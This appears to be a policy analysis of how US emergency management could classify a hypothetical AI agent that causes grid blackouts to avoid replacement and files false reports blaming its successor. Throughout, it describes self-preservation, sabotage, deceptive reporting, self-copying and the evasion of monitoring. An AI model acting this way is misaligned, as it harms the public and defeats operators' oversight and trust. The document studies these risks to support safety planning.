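Still, officials have to classify events with the definitions they have, and under DHS's definition the agent is not an adversary. The department's later work is consistent with this, since in 2023 and 2024 it listed unintended AI behavior separately from attacks. This supports the premise as a description of the current rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is a good one. DHS could reverse the rule by adding a few words to a glossary.

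Another possible objection is that the agent itself intended the harm. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) takes from criminology the idea that harmful behavior arises when motive, capability and weak control come together, and applies it to AI systems. One of its five kinds of "misaligned motive" is self-preservation, an inclination to protect the system's own continued operation, which describes the utility's agent well.

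Using the word "motive" may not commit researchers to the claim that the system wants anything. The framework breaks a risk into parts that people can measure, and a prediction based on those parts can be right whether or not the system has desires. Even if the agent did intend the outages, its intent alone wouldn't make the event a human-caused incident, because FEMA's definition requires both an intentional action and an adversary. But intent would weaken the case for calling the event a technological hazard, because the harm would no longer be unintended.

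### "Unintended harm from a human-made system is technological"

If the agent's intent counts, the outages seem to be neither accidental nor caused by an adversary. But the *Strategic National Risk Assessment 2015 Findings* use the phrase "accidental (non-adversarial)" for grid failures, which seems to treat "accidental" as meaning only that there was no adversary. On that reading, the outages are accidental whatever the agent intended.

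This reading is convenient, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "accidental" a long way. A manager who learned that the agent had chosen which districts to black out would not call the result an accident. The reading also makes the conclusion depend almost entirely on who can be an adversary.

Being classed as technological doesn't prove much either, since FEMA once put mass migration in that category. The agent fits the category better than migration did, because people built it and it disrupted a service that other human-made equipment provides. Planners for technological hazards are also already familiar with blackouts.

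### "A system that turns on its operators has failed"

The obvious objection is that the agent's software ran without a fault and the agent did what its training had shaped it to do.

Training can produce this kind of behavior without anyone noticing. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that spot, which during training had looked the same as learning to collect the coin. The utility's agent might similarly have learned to keep itself in charge. While it was the only system running its part of the network, staying in charge also kept the power on. The two goals first required different actions when the utility planned to replace it.

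The AI system's behavior is a failure only in the broad sense of the word, like a blackout in which no equipment breaks. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) uses a broad definition from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, based on a system's "expected function". The behavior meets that definition because the utility expected a steady supply and honest reports.

The same paper distinguishes a failure, which is an event, from an error, which is a lasting condition that may lead to a failure. By this account, training left an error in the agent, and the error led to a failure when the agent found the replacement plan. Similarly, a dam whose builders made the overflow channel too small behaves exactly as its shape determines, and fails in the first large flood.

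*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) also counts such behavior as a malfunction. It divides malfunctions into misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from what people intended, and "pure malfunction", in which the system stops working as intended for some other reason. Its example of a pure malfunction is the anomalous responses that early GPT models gave to certain odd prompts. The utility's agent is misaligned, so engineers might search its software for a bug of that sort and never find one.

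The failure could also lie in the arrangements around the agent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats control as something people have to do, by setting goals, sensing what is happening, deciding and intervening. If any of these goes wrong, they have lost some control. The utility's managers couldn't sense what was happening because the agent wrote the reports, so they made their decision on false information.

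Dobbe, who studies system safety at Delft University of Technology, follows Leveson in arguing that safety is a property of a whole system, including its people and procedures, so accidents can happen even when every component is reliable. If that is right, the system that failed was the utility's way of running its network, and whether the agent worked as trained hardly matters.

These replies succeed, but their idea of failure may be too broad. If a system fails whenever it does something its owners didn't expect, then a bookkeeper who embezzles has failed too, and so have the accounting procedures that allowed it. Nobody would call embezzlement a technological hazard. The bookkeeper differs from the system because he is a person and can therefore be an adversary. The argument thus depends mostly on the premise about adversaries and only a little on the idea of failure.

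### Who is responsible for a failure

Calling the outages a failure usefully directs attention to the people who trained the agent and gave it control of both the network and the reports. Bengio and colleagues name three features of an AI system's surroundings that affect how bad a loss of control could be: the importance of what the system can affect (such as energy grids), its access to the outside world, and its permissions. People decide all three. If officials treated the agent as an adversary, the utility and the developer could present themselves as its victims, as companies do after a hack.

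But calling an event a failure can also excuse people. Dobbe objected to the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report describing malfunctions as a source of "unintended harm". Dobbe argues that developers are responsible for preventing the kinds of malfunction they can foresee. Stressing that users meant no harm can shift the responsibility onto people who had no realistic way of spotting the problem.

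A disaster can be unintended and still foreseeable. The owners of the Buffalo Creek dam didn't intend a flood, but an engineer could have told them to expect one. Similarly, AI developers have published experiments in which models sabotaged their operators' plans, so a developer could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen an AI system acting against its operators.

The effect on responsibility is a reason to prefer the label "technological", but it does not show that the label is accurate. It is also a fairly weak reason, because a court deciding who should pay for the outages is unlikely to consult FEMA's categories.

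### Fitting the definition without fitting the method

The argument is sound as a reading of the current definitions, but an event can meet the definition of a technological hazard without suiting the methods planners use to estimate the risk from such hazards. Those methods mostly assume that past events are a guide to future ones, that safeguards fail independently, that an event has a clear end, and that the hazard doesn't react to what people do about it. The utility's agent violates all of these assumptions to some extent.

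Analysts could estimate how often dams fail from 50 years of records, but no such records exist for AI agents that resist replacement. Only one of the 17 AI risk assessments that federal agencies completed in January 2024 included an estimate of how likely any risk was. CISA officials told GAO that historical data was limited and might remain so.

Waiting for more data may not help much, because many years of operation can include few attempts to replace the agent. Suppose 20 utilities use the agent for three years without trouble, for a total of 60 years of operation. If only four of them have tried to replace it, there have been only four tests of how it reacts to replacement. An agent that sabotaged half of all replacements would still have a one in 16 chance (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) of sabotaging none of the four.

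The developer may also retrain the agent every year, in which case the record describes versions nobody uses any more. An analyst would have to compile the record partly from reports the agent wrote.

Safeguards are also less independent than they look. An agent could wait to act until one safeguard was out of order, as a saboteur could with the chemical tank. The utility's agent didn't need to wait, because the managers' daily checks and their inquiry into the outages both relied on its reports. It defeated both with false reports.

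Failures at different utilities may also be connected. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents built on the same underlying model may fail in correlated ways, although systems in use have provided little evidence of this yet. Suppose ten utilities use the agent, and each has a 1 percent chance a year of an episode like this one. If the episodes are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 0.4 percent. If they all have the same single possible cause, such as an announcement that the developer will retire the model, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all ten happen together.

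The average is 0.1 episodes a year in both cases, so if each episode did the same damage, the SNRA's measure of risk (frequency times average harm) would also be the same. The difference would still matter to the utilities, because a company with a blackout usually borrows repair crews from its neighbors.

It would also be hard to know when the episode was over. The flood from a broken dam ends when the water has drained away, but the danger from the agent would last as long as it could act, even after the power came back. After removing the agent, the utility would still have to check that it hadn't left a copy running elsewhere. In at least one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues cite, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers.

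The assumption that the hazard doesn't react to precautions probably matters most. If the utility's managers start checking the agent's reports against customer complaints, the agent might switch to shorter outages that fewer customers complain about. A precaution that worked well in its first month could be nearly useless by its third, and an estimate based on the first month would then be much too optimistic.

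Moving the outages to the human-caused category would help only if planners also changed their methods, because DHS used fixed frequencies for attacks in the SNRA too.

### What survives

Even if planners can't say how often an AI agent will cause a blackout, they can use records of ordinary blackouts to estimate the harm almost as well as for any other blackout. That estimate is nearly all they need for a Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA).

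Engineers can also continue to limit the damage that any one component can do. The utility could take its outage figures from meters that the agent can't alter, keep enough staff to run the network by hand, and store its replacement plans where the agent can't read them. These precautions take abilities away from the agent, so they don't depend on a good estimate of how often it would misuse them. One of the 2024 sector assessments proposed backup systems and kill switches for a compromised AI system. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint guidance from several agencies on AI in industrial control systems, recommends oversight mechanisms and incident response plans that cover AI.

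The methods that fit best come from system safety. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts look for ways a system's parts, the people around it and its surroundings can interact to cause an accident, even if no part breaks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers this kind of approach for AI. STPA wouldn't give officials a frequency to compare with that of hurricanes or dam failures. But analysts who applied it to the utility would probably soon notice that managers were relying on the agent for information about itself, and they could fix that without deciding whether the agent was capable of intent.

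## Other ways to classify such a system

The utility's agent, which caused outages and blamed them on the product meant to replace it, meets the definition of a technological hazard but makes the usual methods of estimating one less reliable. Officials have at least four other options. They could widen the human-caused category, add a fourth category, treat AI systems as a separate hazard that cuts across the categories, or plan for the effects regardless of cause.

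### Widening "adversary"

DHS could add AI systems to its list of possible adversaries, which now covers individuals, groups, organizations and governments. Some federal definitions are already broader. The glossary entry *adversary* from NIST, the federal standards agency, repeats the DHS wording but adds a second definition, an "entity" that lacks permission to access information or works to defeat its protections. FEMA's training page *Definitions* lists an "entity" among possible threats, so an AI system could already be a threat without being an adversary under the DHS definition.

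Adding two words to the list would not be enough, though. The DHS definition covers harmful conduct even without intent, so an AI system that caused a blackout by misjudging the next day's demand might then count as an adversary. FEMA's definition of a human-caused incident would still exclude that blackout, because it requires an intentional action. But officials would then have to decide whether a machine can act intentionally, the question they were hoping to avoid. They would also need to drop the name "human-caused" and keep only "adversarial", the other half of the 2011 label.

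The main gain would be a better risk estimate. Suppose the utility plans to replace its agent once every five years, and the agent has a 50 percent chance of finding the plan and a 10 percent chance of sabotaging the replacement if it does. The risk is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1 percent a year. If managers then lock the planning files and cut the chance of finding the plan to 5 percent, an analyst who treats the agent like a faulty valve would conclude that the risk has fallen to 0.1 percent a year.

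An analyst who treats the AI system as an adversary would ask how it will respond to the locked files. If it starts reading invoices and calendars, and works out the plan from them 30 percent of the time, its total chance of knowing the plan is 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.3) = 0.335. The risk is then about 0.67 percent, so locking the files has removed a third of it, not nine-tenths. These inputs are guesses, but the second analyst at least knows that the guess about the system's response matters.

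Like a human attacker, the agent also chose its targets for the effect that hitting them would have. It blacked out the districts due to switch to its replacement first, because outages there would do the most to discredit the replacement.

Preparation would change too. DHS already lists insider threats among adaptive risks, and a utility that saw its AI agent as a possible insider threat would limit the agent's access and have someone else check its work, as a bank does with its cashiers.

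The danger is that investigators would look for a human enemy. DHS's description of the path to an attack includes recruitment, radicalization, training and funding, none of which would lead them to the agent. The agent had blamed the new product in its false reports, so investigators would probably start with the product's maker or with hackers who might have come in through it. Meanwhile, the agent would still be running the network. If officials suspected a foreign government, the mistake could do more damage than the outages.

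However, the present definition encourages the same mistake. If only people can be adversaries, investigators will suspect only people when an outage looks deliberate. A wider definition would add the agent to the suspects, but it would help only if procedures changed too, for example by requiring investigators to disconnect any AI system that controls the affected equipment before they rely on its records.

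### Asking who acted and whether the harm was expected

FEMA's category of human-caused incidents requires both a human actor and an intent to do harm. Researchers who classify AI risks often record the two separately.

The best-known example is the AI Risk Repository, a database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere compiled from other people's lists of AI risks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks. Their "causal taxonomy" asks three questions about each one:

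- **Entity:** did a human or an AI system make the decision or take the action that caused the risk?
- **Intent:** was the result an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** did the risk arise before or after the system's deployment?

Each question also has an "other" answer, for risks that are unclear or mixed. The researchers could classify 1,480 of the risks this way. They attributed 42 percent to AI systems, 38 percent to humans, and 21 percent to interactions between the two or to an unclear source. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35 percent, and 62 percent arose after deployment.

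The definition of intent doesn't mention a mind, so it can apply to the utility's agent, which pursued a goal, staying in charge, and expected the outages to help. Its case is therefore classified as AI, intentional and post-deployment. The team's earlier preprint, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), gives figures for each combination from a version with 1,612 risks. This combination accounted for 5 percent, compared with 15 percent for unintended harm by deployed AI systems and 18 percent for people deliberately using deployed systems to do harm.

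Those percentages measure what the writers of frameworks chose to list, not how often anything happens, and the repository doesn't record likelihood or severity. No one has formally tested whether independent users would classify the same risk the same way. One user might put the utility's case under "other", because managers had given the agent control of both the network and the reports. The project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, notes that people may introduce such behavior during design and development.

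*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, divides risks into four areas by what would reduce them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that matches skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks. In misuse, a user instructs a system to do harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend. In a mistake, it causes harm without knowing it will. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organizations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

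The paper's example of a mistake is also a power failure, in which an agent running a grid overloads a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The utility's agent knew what it was doing, so the outages it caused come under misalignment. The paper lists the key driver of misalignment as "The AI is an adversary", but DHS has not classified AI that way.

The table compares how the schemes classify four blackouts. The last column adds a fourth emergency management category, for AI systems that act against their operators.

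| Cause of the blackout | MIT taxonomy | DeepMind area | With a fourth category |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent overloads a line that it doesn't know is worn out | AI, unintentional | Mistake | Technological |
| A saboteur tells an agent to cut the power | Human, intentional | Misuse | Human-caused |
| The utility's agent cuts the power to avoid replacement | AI, intentional | Misalignment | AI system acting against its operators |
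| Agents at several utilities each follow instructions, but together leave a region short of power | AI, unintentional | Structural risk | Technological |

The DeepMind scheme uses "knowingly" in a special sense. A system knows about a harm if the reason for it lies in the system or its training, where researchers could in principle find it, even if the system couldn't put it into words. If the reason lies only in the surroundings, the harm is a mistake. This definition avoids the question of consciousness, but it makes misalignment very broad. It would include a program that rejects loan applicants from minority groups because of a bias it learned in training, even though no emergency manager would call that program an adversary.

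The scheme also classifies harm by the developer's intentions rather than the operator's. If the agent's developer had secretly trained it to sabotage competitors, the outages would be neither misalignment nor misuse, since both require harm the developer didn't want. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and don't cover everything. The operator's intentions would be the better standard for emergency management.

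The difference in precautions carries over well. Testing, gradual deployment, automatic checks on each action, and more capable systems make mistakes rarer. Greater capability does not fix misalignment, and might only have made the utility's agent better at writing false reports. For misalignment, DeepMind relies on better training and, in case that fails, on monitoring and access controls that treat the system as an untrusted insider.

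### What a fourth category would look like

FEMA could define the new category as incidents that result from actions an AI system chose in pursuit of a goal, against its operators' direction, when no person intended the harm. The last condition keeps incidents caused by hijacked agents in the human-caused category. The definition does not require the system to have expected the harm, so it also covers the January blackout, where the power loss was a side effect. Like a system that cuts power deliberately, the system in that blackout would react to attempts to stop it, which matters more to planners than whether it aimed to cause the outage.

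A national assessment could give the category the same $100 million threshold that the SNRA uses for floods and hurricanes. The January blackout, with $600 million in losses, would meet it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that separates loss of control, the type that would cover such a system, from misuse, accident and systemic risks. The Chinese government's February 2025 emergency plan lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes, cyber attacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). This category is defined by technology rather than cause, so it could presumably include a criminal's use of AI as well as a system that nobody can stop.

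A new category would give officials a place to collect reports of near misses. Analysts need these reports before they can try to estimate the frequency used in a risk estimate, which the category alone wouldn't provide. Analysts using the category would also know to expect a hazard that adapts, without assuming that a person is behind it. Officials would prepare as they would for an untrusted insider, and would add a way to shut the system down that doesn't depend on the system itself.

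The people who would use a "loss of control" category don't agree on what belongs in it. The term appears in California's SB 53, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the AI safety organization Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, finds no "actionable, shared understanding" of it. Officials would also struggle to apply the category on the first day of a blackout, when nobody knows whether an AI agent caused it deliberately, misread a sensor or was following a hacker's instructions.

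This objection is weaker against planning than against record-keeping. Officials write the scenario in a plan, so they can state that the agent is resisting its operators. Records of real incidents would have to stay provisional until investigators finished, as they do for food poisoning.

A more serious objection is that emergency managers don't need a separate category for one kind of event that has yet to cause a disaster. FEMA could add "AI system acting against its operators" to the examples under either existing heading in its planning guide, which would remind communities to consider it just as well as a new category would. The case for a category depends on the difference in method, and it will be stronger if such incidents become common enough for analysts to want to estimate their risk.

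### A cross-cutting hazard

An AI agent can do harm through whatever equipment it controls. It can cause a blackout at a utility, a toxic release at a chemical plant, or a flood at a dam. FEMA could therefore treat AI systems as it treated grid failures in 2015, when it studied those failures separately from the main comparison to avoid counting the same harm twice.

Grid failure is only a partial precedent for classifying an AI system as cross-cutting. It was cross-cutting because many hazards can cause it, while an AI system would qualify because of the many hazards it can cause. Cyber attacks are more like an AI system in this respect. FEMA noted in 2015 that they could cause power failures, financial failures and data breaches, but it left them in the human-caused category.

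The drawback of this approach is that nobody could properly compare AI with other hazards. Suppose chemical releases kill ten people a year and dam failures six, and AI systems cause one of the deaths in each group. With AI on a separate list, nobody would count those two deaths twice in a total. But one of the two deaths listed for AI would also be among the six for dams, so a budget office would have no sound way to rank AI against dams.

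FEMA accepted such overlapping lists as long as readers understood the overlap and nobody added the figures together. Analysts could also subtract the overlap, listing nine deaths for chemical releases, five for dams and two for AI. This makes the figures comparable again, but analysts would need to know the cause of every incident.

The loss is small at present because there are no frequencies to compare. The label would also have a practical benefit, because planners for each of the other hazards would have to ask whether an AI system could cause it or interfere with the response. The people responsible for a dam might check that staff can still close its gates by hand. Planners might also notice that a dam, a chemical plant and a utility all use agents built on the same model, which no single entry would show. Only the definition would remain unsettled, since "cross-cutting" describes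 how a hazard relates to others, not whether an AI system is an adversary.

### Planning for the effects

The last option is to leave the system unclassified. After the first step of a THIRA, communities mostly plan from numbers of people and hours, which don't depend on why the power failed. Officials would only have to estimate how many customers could lose power, how many of them would need a warm place to sleep, and how many rely on medical equipment at home. They wouldn't have to change any definition or estimate how often such an event would occur.

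This approach covers a great deal. Whether a storm or an agent cut the power, hospitals need generators, residents need shelter and accurate information, and crews need to know which lines to restore first. It also works for causes that nobody has thought of. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for resilience on similar grounds, warning that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of the environment.

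Standard targets for restoring power assume that it stays on once restored. Suppose 12 districts are dark and crews can reconnect four a day. After a storm, the work takes three days. If an AI agent cuts off three more districts each night, five are still dark after a week. The community could meet every target for crews and equipment and still have people without power, because its plan had no step for finding and removing the agent. If the crews relied on the agent's reports, they might also go to the wrong districts.

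Restoring power also doesn't prevent a repeat. Someone has to work out why the agent caused the outage, look for copies of it, and warn other utilities that use the same product. A community that knew only the number of customers affected might well let the utility switch the agent back on. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends secure design and a stronger safety culture among developers, and a target for shelter beds would not lead anyone to either measure.

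Supporters of all-hazards planning can reasonably reply that it already allows annexes for particular causes. Planners could write one for any source of harm that is still active and reacts to responders. It would apply to a gunman in a building, a hacker in a network and an AI agent on a grid, so responders could use the annex without first deciding which category the AI agent belongs to.

For AI systems, part of the annex would need federal help. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers of the most capable systems notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and that the agency coordinate emergency containment where appropriate. Officials would also need practice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that RAND has run an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times,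 with participants playing the president's senior security advisers. County emergency managers and utility engineers would need their own exercises because they would be disconnecting the equipment.

### The five approaches compared

The table sets the four alternatives beside the present technological label, as each would apply to the utility's agent.

| Approach | Definitions | Risk estimate | Preparation | Main weakness |
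|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technological hazard | No change | Past failures, which are a poor guide | Backups, manual control, better design | Assumes the hazard doesn't react |
| Human-caused incident | "Adversary" includes AI systems | Allows for adaptation, but with guessed inputs | Insider precautions and a criminal investigation | May send investigators after a person |
| Fourth category | New heading based on who acted and against whose direction | Allows for adaptation, with no human assumed | Insider precautions and independent shutdown | Hard to apply early, and has few cases |
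| Cross-cutting hazard | Separate list; intent left open | Not comparable with other hazards | A check within every other hazard's plan | No basis for ranking |
| Effects only | No change | Size of the harm, without its frequency | Shelter, generators, repairs | No step for stopping the agent or preventing a repeat |

Some of these approaches can be combined. A county could plan for the effects, add the annex for an active source, and leave the agent under "technological" without losing much. A national assessment is more constrained because it must estimate a frequency, and an estimate based on the agent's record of good behavior would be badly wrong. The most useful change for a national assessment is to record who acted and whether the harm was expected in two separate fields. Analysts could then choose a method suited to a hazard that reacts, even if FEMA never adds a fourth category.
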